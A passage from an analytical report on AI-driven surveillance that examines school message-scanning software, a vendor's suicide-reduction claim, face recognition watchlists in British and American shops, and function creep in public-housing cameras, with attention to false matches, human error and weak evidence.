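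New Franklin, by contrast, has about 400 pupils. Even 200,000 alerts would be 500 per pupil, and spending ten seconds on each alert would take about 555 hours. Jackie Starke, a former teacher who works for the district as a consulting technology director, told The Pitch that she looks for patterns and moves some pupils who often set off alerts up the priority list. That is a sensible way to cope, but it means one person informally ranks children using alerts that nobody has time to check.

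### An arrest in Tennessee

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee teased her in an online chat about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." She was using her school account, and Gaggle flagged the message.

Police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her family's lawsuit against the school system, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her for a psychological evaluation and moved her to an alternative school for 20 days. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, told Lurye that the comment was wrong and stupid but not a threat in context.

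The software flagged a sentence about killing people, as it was designed to do. The adults who handled the alert had little room for judgement, because a state law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". His criticism is fair, but schools do not have to use the product as his company intends. Control by the vendor would have helped only in part. Gaggle can decide how much of a conversation to send with an alert, and the earlier teasing would have explained this one, but the company cannot exempt a school from a state reporting law.

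The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213* (2025) links to a similar case from September 2025, in which a Gaggle alert led to the arrest of a 15-year-old in Volusia County, Florida. The pupil said the threat was not serious.

### What scanning exposes

Gaggle saves a screenshot to show a school what set off an alert. When reporters asked Vancouver's district what kinds of content its software flagged, the district mistakenly sent them links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents. The files had no password, so anyone with a link could read a named child's writing about depression, eating disorders or a violent boyfriend. The district apologised.

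Gaggle has since changed the system so that a link works without a login for only 72 hours. The company says it needs that period because emergency contacts often open alerts on their phones late at night. Three days is long for an emergency, but a single update by the vendor can protect every district, and no district could have fixed the links itself.

The files had revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six pupils to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff had found it helpful. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 18% of LGBTQ+ pupils said the software had outed them or someone they knew. Dozens of pupils at a large school could report the same incident,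 so the share who were outed themselves must be much smaller. In early 2023 Gaggle announced that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian". This removed one cause of outing, but alerts about self-harm, like the one reported in Durham, could still out pupils.

Pupils also change what they write. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Her father had asked whether she could use her own computer, but the district refused. A counsellor in Vancouver said that pupils "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". Pupils with the most to hide will probably learn to avoid a scanner the longer their school uses it, and its miss rate would then rise without anyone at the school noticing.

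### The counsellors' case

When Tracy Clements was director of counselling in Neosho, Missouri, a company offered her an early version of Beacon, and she told it she had no time for its toys. Within weeks she received an alert about a pupil's search on overdoses. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the house and found pills on the kitchen table. She got the pupil help and, she told The Pitch, "cried the whole way home". GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools* states that Clements now works for GoGuardian, but her account does not rely on the company's figures.

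She says scanning works because "kids are more honest with Google". It alerted her to polite pupils with good grades whom no teacher had worried about. Pupils can also use scanning to ask for help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a child who may have been trafficked wrote messages knowing that a member of staff would read them. School officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those were real, many parents would accept 800 pointless alerts.

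The benefit of an alert depends on what the school does next. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that extra alerts will not prevent more suicides in a school with too few counsellors. In the 2023–24 school year, Owasso's schools received 168 harassment alerts and 281 suicide alerts. That year a nonbinary pupil, Nex Benedict, died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Those families had told the school directly, so more detection would not have fixed the district's failure to act.

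RAND's 2023 report, which Boudreaux co-wrote, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from AI monitoring of pupils. It drew on interviews with parents, advocates and school staff, and advised districts to tell families about the software and ask for their views, according to K-12 Dive. But it also called the tools a potentially useful part of suicide prevention. Since then, the main new evidence of a benefit has come from GoGuardian.

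### The claim of 26% fewer suicides

GoGuardian says that youth suicide rates in 2021–22 were 26% lower in counties that actively used Beacon. The figure comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a paper posted in 2025. It compares 65 counties where schools kept using Beacon with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. Afterwards the Beacon counties' average was 26.4% lower, and the gap remained after adjustment for population and region. The paper states that causal inferences from the data are limited. GoGuardian (2025) repeats that caution in its post about the study but says the findings "strongly suggest" a meaningful role for tools like Beacon.

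The method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time. Suppose both groups had an annual rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 young people before the pandemic, and afterwards the rate was 8.1 in the Beacon counties and 11 in the others. The gap is the effect of Beacon only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that. A district that buys suicide-detection software is probably taking other steps to prevent suicide. Neosho had an anonymous tip line before it adopted Beacon, according to GoGuardian's *From Crisis to Care*. The study also counted only "sustained" use. If some districts dropped the product after a death, their counties would be missing from the Beacon group, and the remaining counties would look safer than Beacon's buyers as a whole.

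The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A county's youth suicide rate covers every young person who lives there, including those at schools without Beacon. If half of them attended schools that used it, Beacon would have had to prevent about 53% of suicides among pupils at those schools to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. If a third did, the figure would be 79%. However, many of the comparison counties must have used Gaggle, Bark or another scanner, and if such tools save lives, the study's estimate of Beacon's effect would be too low.

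A study of 988, the American suicide hotline that opened in 2022, shows how to test such a claim more rigorously. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers compared actual suicides with the number expected without the hotline, then looked for patterns that should appear if the hotline had caused the difference. The gap was larger in the ten states where calls had risen most, and smaller among people over 65, who use the line less. England, which had no comparable service, showed no similar change. According to Scientific American, the researchers still found fewer suicides than expected when they left out the pandemic years.

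GoGuardian's data would allow similar checks. If Beacon reduces youth suicides, they should fall most in the counties where it covers the most pupils, and the fall should begin when each district switches it on. The suicide rate among adults over 30 in the same counties should not change. If it fell too, something other than Beacon probably contributed.

The best test would be to take districts that want the software and choose at random which get it first. For an 80% chance of detecting a 26% fall in suicides, the group without the software would have to be large enough for about 200 suicides to be expected. If the rate among pupils is roughly 4 per 100,000 a year, each group would need about 5 million pupils for one year, or half as many for two. A large vendor or a federal agency could organise that, but a district of 5,000 pupils could not tell from its own suicide figures whether the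 software works, even over a lifetime. The trial could be much smaller if it counted suicide attempts that reach a hospital, because attempts are far more common than deaths.

Neosho had eight suicides in the four years before Beacon and none in the four years after. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, four years without a suicide would be very unlikely. But districts look for help after their worst years, and the years that follow are usually better anyway. At a rate of 4 per 100,000 pupils a year, a district of nearly 5,000 would have no suicides in four years about 45% of the time. Clements gives Beacon only part of the credit and also points to the community's earlier work on coping skills.

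GoGuardian also says that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to its footnote, this is the number of pupils about whom Beacon sent an alert for risk of harm. GoGuardian is therefore assuming that every alert was right, that every pupil would otherwise have come to harm and that the school's response always worked.

Better evidence is possible where incidents are easy to see and can be counted before and after a system is introduced. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance*, a study of the Stockholm metro, reports signs of a preventive effect after AI cameras came into use at stations.

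### Two lawsuits

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They allege that scanning their files is an unconstitutional search and interferes with student journalism. Administrators had agreed in 2024 to exempt the student journalists from Gaggle, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured the exemption. The district denies violating the pupils' rights and says it needs such software to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law on internet safety in schools.

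The district's $162,000 contract with Gaggle, signed in 2023, ended in summer 2025, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. The district switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a school board vote, then argued that the change should end the case. In April 2026 the federal judge, Kathryn Vratil, disagreed, writing that apart from changing vendors, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior" (quoted in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). The free-speech and search claims against the district continue.

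Vratil removed the school board and two administrators from the case. She also dismissed the graduates' requests for court orders against the monitoring because the district no longer monitors them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). Dismissing these requests once pupils graduate makes it harder for them to challenge a scanner. The jury trial will begin in January 2027, some 17 months after the pupils sued, and anyone in their final year when the case began will have left school by then.

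The pupils' biggest win so far has been over public records. They asked for documents about the change of vendor in October 2025, and the district put the cost of handling the requests at almost $13,000. Vratil found that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. In July 2026 she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 towards the pupils' legal costs (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*), about 70% of the price of the Gaggle contract.

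A Texas trial court, by contrast, ruled for a school district that kept its keywords secret. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Grapevine-Colleyville school district for records of how it monitors pupils. The district withheld the keywords and websites that it flags or blocks, arguing that releasing them would endanger its computer network. The institute sued in March 2025 and lost a year later. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District* lists the case as concluded. Schools can add their own words to a vendor's standard list, so without the district's list, parents cannot find out whether it scans for anything besides danger.

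## Machine error, human error and watchlists: face recognition in shops

Face recognition in a shop checks whether the person at the door is the person in a stored picture. That question has a definite answer, unlike a school counsellor's question of what a pupil meant by a worrying message. But a correct match doesn't show that the person ever stole anything, and staff can still approach the wrong customer.

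The British company Facewatch runs the UK's largest face recognition network for shops, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. Its customers include the chains Sainsbury's, B&M, Home Bargains and Sports Direct, as well as Spar and Budgens, convenience brands whose shops often belong to independent owners. A corner shop owner gets much the same service as a supermarket, but has no security department to run it.

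### One face against a list

A camera at the entrance photographs each person who comes in. The software turns the face into a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person, and compares it with every entry on the watchlist. 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026) explains that police cameras work the same way. The software that some churches use at their doors also works this way.

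Let f be the chance that the software wrongly matches a shopper with one particular entry, and N the number of entries. The chance of getting one comparison right is 1 − f, and the chance of getting all N right is (1 − f)^N, if the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million and the list has 5,000 entries, the system will make about five false matches for every 1,000 shoppers. The table gives the number per 1,000 shoppers for other values.

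| Entries on the watchlist | f = 1 in 10 million | f = 1 in a million | f = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 49 | 393 |

Real comparisons are not quite independent, because a shopper who looks like someone on the watchlist today will still look like that person next week. A few regular customers therefore probably get most of the false matches.

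In good systems, f is lower than one in a million. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live face recognition that police in London and South Wales use on crowds. The software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. This tenfold increase is as expected from the formula, and f works out at about one in 60 million. At that rate, a supermarket with 2,000 customers a day and a watchlist of 5,000 people would get a false match about every six days.

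Facewatch limits false matches in two ways, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post that draws on a 2022 legal complaint against the company. Each shop gets a local watchlist instead of the national one, with entries from within eight miles in London and up to 46 miles in very rural areas. Two algorithms check each face, one after the other, before a person looks at the match. If the algorithms' mistakes were unrelated, the second would remove nearly all the false matches, but a close lookalike will probably fool both.

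### What 99.98% is a share of

Facewatch and Sainsbury's both say the system is 99.98% accurate. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Facewatch sent just over 50,000 alerts in April 2026. If the accuracy figure means that 99.98% of alerts show the right person, about ten of those alerts would have been wrong.

It could also mean that the software correctly handles 99.98% of all the faces it scans. If the cameras scan 50 million faces a month, an error rate of 0.02% would be 10,000 mistakes. If those were all false alerts, one alert in five would flag the wrong person. Neither figure would measure how many people on the watchlist walk in unnoticed.

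In a supermarket trial in New Zealand, the share of scans handled without a false alert was much higher than the share of alerts that staff confirmed. The grocery company Foodstuffs North Island tested face recognition in 25 of its shops in 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner reported that the cameras made about 226 million scans and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. Even if the other 534 were all mistakes, the software handled more than 99.999% of scans without a false alert, but staff confirmed only 69% of its alerts. Some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been correct, for instance if the person left before anyone could check.

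Facewatch's alerts may well be more reliable than that, because its own reviewers see a match before the shop does. But SmarterArticles points out that nobody has independently audited the 99.98% figure and that the company judges its own matches. A shop owner could ask Facewatch what share of its alerts were wrong and what sample that share is based on.

### Race and the threshold

Press reports about Facewatch often quote a second set of figures from the National Physical Laboratory. Carroll gives the false positive rate for "facial recognition technology" as 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. These figures are for police software, not a shop system. The software compares pictures of suspects with photographs in the Police National Database, as the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) makes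 clear. Police chiefs raised its threshold to reduce bias and then lowered it again.

The laboratory's 2023 test of live police cameras found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the threshold the police used. At lower thresholds, the software made more false matches for black people. Neither test covered Facewatch, but together they show that the size of the gap between groups depends on both the algorithm and the threshold.

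NIST's results support this. Its 2019 study of demographic differences found that when algorithms compared pairs of photographs, many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two people of African or East Asian descent than two white people. In searches of a whole database, some algorithms showed no such gap, and these were also among the most accurate. In NIST's continuing tests, the leading algorithms now find more than 99% of people in a database of 1.6 million police photographs, at a threshold that produces a false match in about three of every 1,000 searches. The people in those photographs faced the camera in decent light, whereas a shopper may be wearing a hood and looking at a phone.

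If f is ten times higher for one group of customers, their false match rate is one column to the right in the table. With 5,000 entries, 49 in every 1,000 of them would get a false match, compared with five in every 1,000 other customers. A shop can't detect this from its own alerts unless somebody records who was wrongly matched. The company did not do so in the New Zealand trial, and Consumer NZ quotes the Māori data specialist Karaitiana Taiuru criticising the company for the omission.

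### The wrong match, the wrong customer and the wrong list

Software errors are the hardest to find among the British cases. In May 2024 the BBC reported that the face recognition system at a Home Bargains in Manchester had flagged a 19-year-old woman less than a minute after she came in to buy chocolate, and that staff had searched her bag and thrown her out. Facewatch later admitted an error in a letter to her. In early 2026 Sainsbury's said that Facewatch's technology had never wrongly identified anyone in its shops. That may be true, but a false match leads to no complaint if the manager who looks at it does nothing.

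Staff can also receive a correct alert and approach the wrong person. On January 27, 2026, three employees of the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, stopped Warren Rajah. One looked from her phone to his face and nodded to the others, and they told him to leave without his shopping. They had mistaken him for someone on the watchlist who was also in the shop, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error*.

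Sainsbury's gave the shop's managers more training, but similar mistakes followed elsewhere. In August, staff in East Dulwich ordered Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, to leave although he had scanned his purchases and his loyalty card. Sainsbury's said that employees had mishandled a valid alert, and it suspended the system in that shop, as Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports. In Bromley, staff mistook Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, for someone the system had flagged and banned her from every Sainsbury's in the country, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026). Three known cases do not prove that the training failed, because Sainsbury's expanded the system from seven shops in January to more than 55 by July, and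 the number of alerts must have grown several times over.

Face recognition can also identify someone correctly and still lead to a false accusation, if that person was wrongly put on the watchlist. On April 9, 2025, Byron Long bought a £7 packet of cat treats at a B&M in Cardiff. When he came back on April 29, staff told him in front of other customers that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75. The CCTV footage showed him paying. Facewatch said that users must confirm that the incidents they submit are accurate, and that it had suspended the user responsible (Shipton, 2026, *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*).

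Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that staff told Long the footage was due for deletion three days later. Without the footage he could not have proved that he had paid, and he might have stayed on the watchlist.

An entry requires little evidence. Staff at a subscribing shop write a short report and attach a picture, and SmarterArticles notes that they need no police report, charge or conviction. Facewatch calls the people on its list "known offenders", but "people suspected by a shop employee" would be more accurate. The entry then goes to every subscriber within the radius. The Spar owner who receives it has never met the person and has only a line of text and a photograph as evidence.

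Some false entries may be deliberate. A former security guard told The Guardian that shops using Facewatch had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). This is one person's account and doesn't show how often it happens. It is plausible, though, because a guard with a grudge needs only a picture and a believable accusation. More accurate software would make this worse for the victim, since it would recognise them more reliably in every shop nearby.

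### The defence of human error

Facewatch and its customers blame nearly all of these cases on human error. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* reports that Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, said three cases in The Guardian's investigation came from "human error in the way processes were carried out in-store" and were extremely rare compared with more than 500,000 alerts a year.

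The defence is partly right. Guards wrongly accused customers long before face recognition, relying on memory or a photograph taped behind the till, and nobody counted those mistakes either. If Facewatch replaced a guard's hunch with a clear picture, it might have reduced the number of wrongful accusations. To find out, someone would have to compare wrongful ejections in similar shops with and without the system.

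Fisher's comparison sets a few publicised mistakes against all alerts, so it doesn't count shoppers who leave in embarrassment and never complain. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group that campaigns against the system, says it was in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people in one year. Even if the true number were fifty times higher, about one in every 480 alerts would be wrong, which most shop managers would probably consider a good record. If the company's own figure refers to alerts, the software should produce about 100 wrong matches a year for staff to catch.

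However, if Sainsbury's counts the human check as a safeguard, it should also count that check's failures. Its announcement of the rollout, *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), gives the 99.98% accuracy figure and the review by "trained colleagues" in the same sentence, as reasons to trust the system. Customers care about the accuracy of the whole process, from the watchlist entry to the moment staff approach them. If staff approach the wrong person after only one alert in 1,000, they will make 50 mistakes a month across Facewatch's network, five times as many as the software makes on the more favourable reading of its accuracy.

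One in 1,000 may be optimistic. In a 2014 experiment by White, Kemp and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people in front of them and accepted a picture of someone else 14% of the time. The officers did this for a living and had no queue of shoppers to serve. A cashier in a Budgens may do it a few times a week, using a picture on a phone, while the possible thief is already in the shop.

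Isabelle Moeller, head of the Biometrics Institute, an industry body, wrote on LinkedIn that "you cannot separate the use of biometric technology from the policy and process" around it. The regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view. Its *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* says that any human input must be active and have a meaningful influence on the outcome. An employee who glances at a phone and nods may not meet that standard.

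Better design would prevent some of these human errors. An alert that showed the entrance picture beside the watchlist picture, with the person's clothes and the time of arrival, would have helped the staff who stopped Rajah. Facewatch could also refuse any watchlist entry submitted without a video clip of the alleged theft, and keep the clip for as long as the entry lasted. It could make either change for all its customers at once because it runs the shared list. Face-Six would find this much harder because its church customers keep their databases on their own computers.

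Facewatch has a commercial reason to avoid a stricter rule for adding people to its watchlist. It publicises record numbers of alerts as proof of its value, and a stricter rule would shorten the list and produce fewer alerts.

People who want to clear their names find it hard to learn whose mistake it was. Pavlyuk reports in *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender* that Sainsbury's staff referred Rajah to a poster, which directed him to Facewatch. Facewatch required a copy of his passport and a photograph before telling him that he was not on its database, then sent him back to Sainsbury's, which offered him a £75 voucher. The identity check is reasonable, because Facewatch shouldn't tell a stranger whether somebody else is a suspected thief. Ian Clayton, 67, was made to leave a Home Bargains in Chester by staff. When he rang the number on the poster, he heard a recording telling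 him to send an email. He had to make a formal request for his data to learn that the system had wrongly linked him to a theft.

In July 2026 Facewatch said it would also notify the police within about four seconds when certain people on its list enter a shop (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). The plan covers only the most serious entries on the list. No manager can check a match in four seconds, so a manager who rejects the match would have to recall the police. At Kenwood High School, officers never received word that a gun alert had been cancelled.

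### What shops gain

British shops suffer almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 incidents of violence against staff a year, according to industry estimates in the ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026). In interim results from a survey by the shop workers' union Usdaw, 48% of staff said a customer had threatened them and 9% said a customer had assaulted them. A warning that a violent person has just come in could let a lone cashier lock the till or call a colleague.

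Sainsbury's says that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its trial shops, and that 92% of offenders did not come back. The trial took place in a superstore in Sydenham, London, and a small shop in Bath. The Independent reported that it would last eight weeks from September 2025. The fall was in recorded incidents (Sledge, 2026, *Sainsbury's rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply*), meaning those that staff wrote down.

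The company's announcement gives no number of incidents, no earlier period for comparison and no comparison shops. A fall from 260 incidents to 140 would be far too large to be chance. A fall from 26 to 14 is also 46%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twelve. Sainsbury's may have chosen these shops because crime there was unusually high, in which case it would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Some thieves may also have moved to a nearby shop, perhaps a convenience store without cameras.

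Sainsbury's presumably learns that an offender has returned only when the system recognises them, so the 92% counted as staying away would include anyone who came back in a mask or whom the software missed. Many people who steal from a shop would not return within eight weeks even without face recognition.

An independent evaluator designed and oversaw the New Zealand trial, which compared 25 shops that had face recognition with 25 that did not. The estimated fall in serious harmful behaviour was 16%. The two trials differ in country, length and definitions, so the results don't show that Sainsbury's exaggerated. But 16% is the better guide to what a shop owner should expect, because any general change in crime would also have affected the comparison shops. A reduction of that size is still worth having for people who face threats at work.

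Facewatch estimates that it prevented £64 million of theft in a year. That is a little more than £100 for each of its roughly 600,000 alerts, so Facewatch seems to assume that people on the list would otherwise steal about £100 of goods per visit, on average. Some would steal, but others come in only to shop. The company also commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,133 adults, in which 69.5% supported using face recognition to identify repeat offenders and protect shop workers. Support might have been lower if the question had explained how people get on the list.

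### The regulator's warnings

The ICO told Facewatch in February 2022 that the company had broken data protection law, including rules on fairness, data retention and children's rights. It also found that Facewatch had not balanced shops' interests against the rights of the people scanned. The ICO closed the case in 2023 without a penalty after Facewatch gave assurances and accepted its advice. In its closing letter, it warned that it would return to the matter if it received reports of further incidents. Facewatch publicised the outcome as approval, which Big Brother Watch disputes, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*.

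Reports of further incidents followed. By February 2026 the ICO was asking B&M and Facewatch for information about Byron Long's case. At the end of November, SmarterArticles still counted eight breaches and no enforcement. The ICO's leniency in 2023 is defensible, since Facewatch did change some practices, such as cutting the time it keeps repeat offenders' pictures from two years to one. But the warning has had little visible effect on how people are added to the watchlist, which is where Long's case went wrong.

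In July 2026 the ICO published *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, guidance for small retailers. It allows face recognition but requires a shop to show that it has considered alternatives and assessed the risk of identifying the wrong person, and to decide case by case whether somebody belongs on a watchlist. The last requirement is difficult for Facewatch subscribers because their watchlists include people other shops chose.

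The guidance also describes a cheaper method. In its hypothetical example, a shopkeeper named Ruth, whose cashier was violently attacked, puts one picture of the attacker behind the counter where only staff can see it, and sets a date to review it. Her watchlist has one entry, and she saw the evidence herself. She will miss offenders from other towns, and her staff may not notice the attacker when they are busy, but she can correct a mistake by taking down the picture.

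### Rite Aid

Large companies make these mistakes too. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had loaded blurred pictures from security cameras and phones into it, and had barely trained the employees who acted on its alerts. According to the agency, staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police, and false matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

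Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that barred it for five years from using face recognition for security and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. According to the complaint, the vendor's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy, so Rite Aid should have known that it needed to do its own testing.

Over one five-day period, Rite Aid's system produced more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist picture, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. One person could not have visited that many shops on both coasts in five days, so nearly all the alerts must have been false. Each shop received only about seven on average, and a manager in Seattle had no way of knowing about the alerts in New York. Rite Aid's head office had the records to see the pattern, and a short program that flagged any face matched in two distant places within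 an hour would have caught it. An independent Spar or Budgens could not run that check on its own alerts, but Facewatch, which handles the alerts for all of them, could.

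## Change of purpose: landlords and small employers

A landlord might install a camera against burglars and later use it to count the nights a tenant's boyfriend stays. Scholars call this change of purpose function creep. Better software or better-trained staff would have spared most of the shoppers whom British shops wrongly accused, but they would not help this tenant, because the camera's record may be accurate every time.

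### When the tool is right

Suppose a landlord with 30 flats has two burglaries, puts a face recognition camera in the lobby and tells the tenants it is there to spot burglars. If the software mistakes a tenant's brother for a man on the landlord's barred list, that is an error. If the caretaker, against instructions, looks up when his former girlfriend comes home, that is abuse. If the landlord starts checking who has overnight guests and sends warning letters under the lease, that is a change of purpose. If he had told the tenants at the start that the camera would enforce the guest rule, sending the same letters would be a planned use, though tenants might resent it just as much.

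| Kind of harm | Is the tool's result right? | Do staff follow the owner's rules? | Does the use match the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abuse | Yes | No | No |
| Planned harmful use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change of purpose | Yes | Yes | No |

A better algorithm reduces errors, and a log of who searched for whom discourages abuse. Tenants can object to a planned use before the camera goes up, but they have no such opportunity when the landlord later changes its purpose, because that requires no new equipment and perhaps not even a meeting.

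*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The warning letters fit this definition well. Checking who is in the building at night looks like a small step from looking for burglars, but it turns a system that protects tenants into one that collects evidence against them. The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of the term, since a landlord who openly announced the new use would not be making an imperceptible change.

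Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, objects to the term because there is nothing "intrinsically bad" in widening the use of a technology, which hackers and artists do constantly. The objection is right about many cases. A landlord who uses the burglary footage to help a tenant find a lost child has changed its purpose, and nobody would mind. The guest letters are different because the footage is now used against the people who accepted the camera for their own protection.

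The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has published a more pessimistic view, in which function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate. That is true of video, which captures everything in view whatever the owner intended, but less true of a sensor that measures only one thing, such as an ordinary smoke alarm, which a landlord cannot use to count guests.

An accurate tool can also make an old rule much harsher without any change to its wording. Suppose each of 50 households breaks a minor rule five times a year, and the landlord can start an eviction after three recorded breaches. If staff notice one breach in 20, a household has about a 1 in 860 chance of reaching three in a year, so the building would have about one such case every 17 years. If software catches every breach, all 50 households reach three within the year. The landlord will not evict all of them, so he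 can choose whom to evict.

### Housing cameras and evictions

The best-known examples come from American public housing. HUD, the federal housing department, has helped local agencies buy cameras through grants meant to fight crime. The Washington Post's *Eyes on the poor*, published in May 2023, showed that some agencies were also using cameras to punish tenants for minor lease violations. The reporters read court records, interviewed tenants and legal aid lawyers, and contacted administrators at more than 60 agencies in 27 states that had received the grants.

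In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the housing agency used software to search hours of recordings for any movement near the doors of tenants it suspected of breaking the rules on overnight guests. Gavin Bates, a legal aid lawyer there, said evidence from the system "regularly appears" in his clients' eviction cases. John Stasiulewicz, who runs security for public housing in Steubenville, Ohio, monitors 161 cameras and said he routinely uses them to enforce housing rules, for example when a tenant may be letting in unauthorised guests.

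Search software makes this kind of enforcement practical. Thirty nights of footage from one corridor, at eight hours a night, would take 240 hours to watch at normal speed and 15 hours at sixteen times that speed. Few housing officers would spend that long proving that a tenant's boyfriend had stayed too often. Software that picks out the minutes when something moved near the door might cut the job to half an hour.

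In Scott County, Virginia, cameras use face recognition to scan everyone who walks past for people barred from public housing. Keeping out barred people is an ordinary security purpose, so this is closer to a planned use than to a change of purpose. The main risk is a wrong match, as in shops. The system would become a change of purpose if the housing agency began using the same cameras to keep a record of tenants' visitors.

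A HUD spokeswoman, Christina Wilkes, told the Post that the department had never intended its grants to help punish tenants for breaking their leases, but that such use "is not a violation of the grant terms". HUD could have written its intention into those terms, and agencies would then have had to choose between taking the money and pursuing the evictions. HUD's ban on buying face recognition with safety grants does not cover software that searches for movement near a door.

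The Post found no data on how often agencies use cameras in this way. *Surveillance Technology in Public Housing*, a University of Michigan white paper (Carr, 2024), nevertheless states that agencies used twice as much footage of minor breaches in 2022 as in 2021, and that eviction rates in public housing doubled. It cites the Post's article for both claims, so it adds no new evidence of how common the practice is. Evictions would have risen in 2022 anyway, because a federal order had halted many of them until August 2021.

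The paper also repeats the Post's finding that public housing officials in Rolette, North Dakota, installed 107 cameras to watch up to 100 residents. Carr calculates that this is 1.1 cameras per resident, compared with two per inmate at the Rikers Island jail complex in New York, and adds that Rolette is not typical. The number of cameras indicates how much an agency can see, but not how it uses the footage. An agency with ten cameras that regularly searches its footage for guests could harm more tenants than one with 107 cameras whose footage nobody watches.

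### What the housing department has promised

Housing agencies seem unsure what they may use their tools for. Of the ten agencies that federal auditors interviewed for GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), six wanted HUD to clarify the permitted uses of face recognition, including whether they could share data with the police. Six wanted to know what counts as a tenant's consent, such as whether a sign on the wall is enough. Five asked about managing the data, including how long to keep pictures of people who have moved out. Only one asked about accuracy, the issue advocates and the press discuss most often. The auditors caution that ten agencies cannot represent all 3,300.

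HUD first refused to write more guidance, saying in part that it would have to survey all the agencies to learn what they needed. GAO replied that the risks were already well documented and that HUD did not need a survey. By December 2025 HUD had agreed to issue guidance on permitted uses, consent, data and accuracy. It gave no date, and GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

A list of permitted uses would help agencies that want to behave well, and it would help tenants in court, because their lawyers could point to a use that was not on the list. It would do less to restrain an agency that describes its purpose as "safety", which can cover both an armed robbery and a pram left in a corridor. The guidance would have to specify whether "safety" includes enforcing ordinary lease terms.

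### Sensors in tenants' homes

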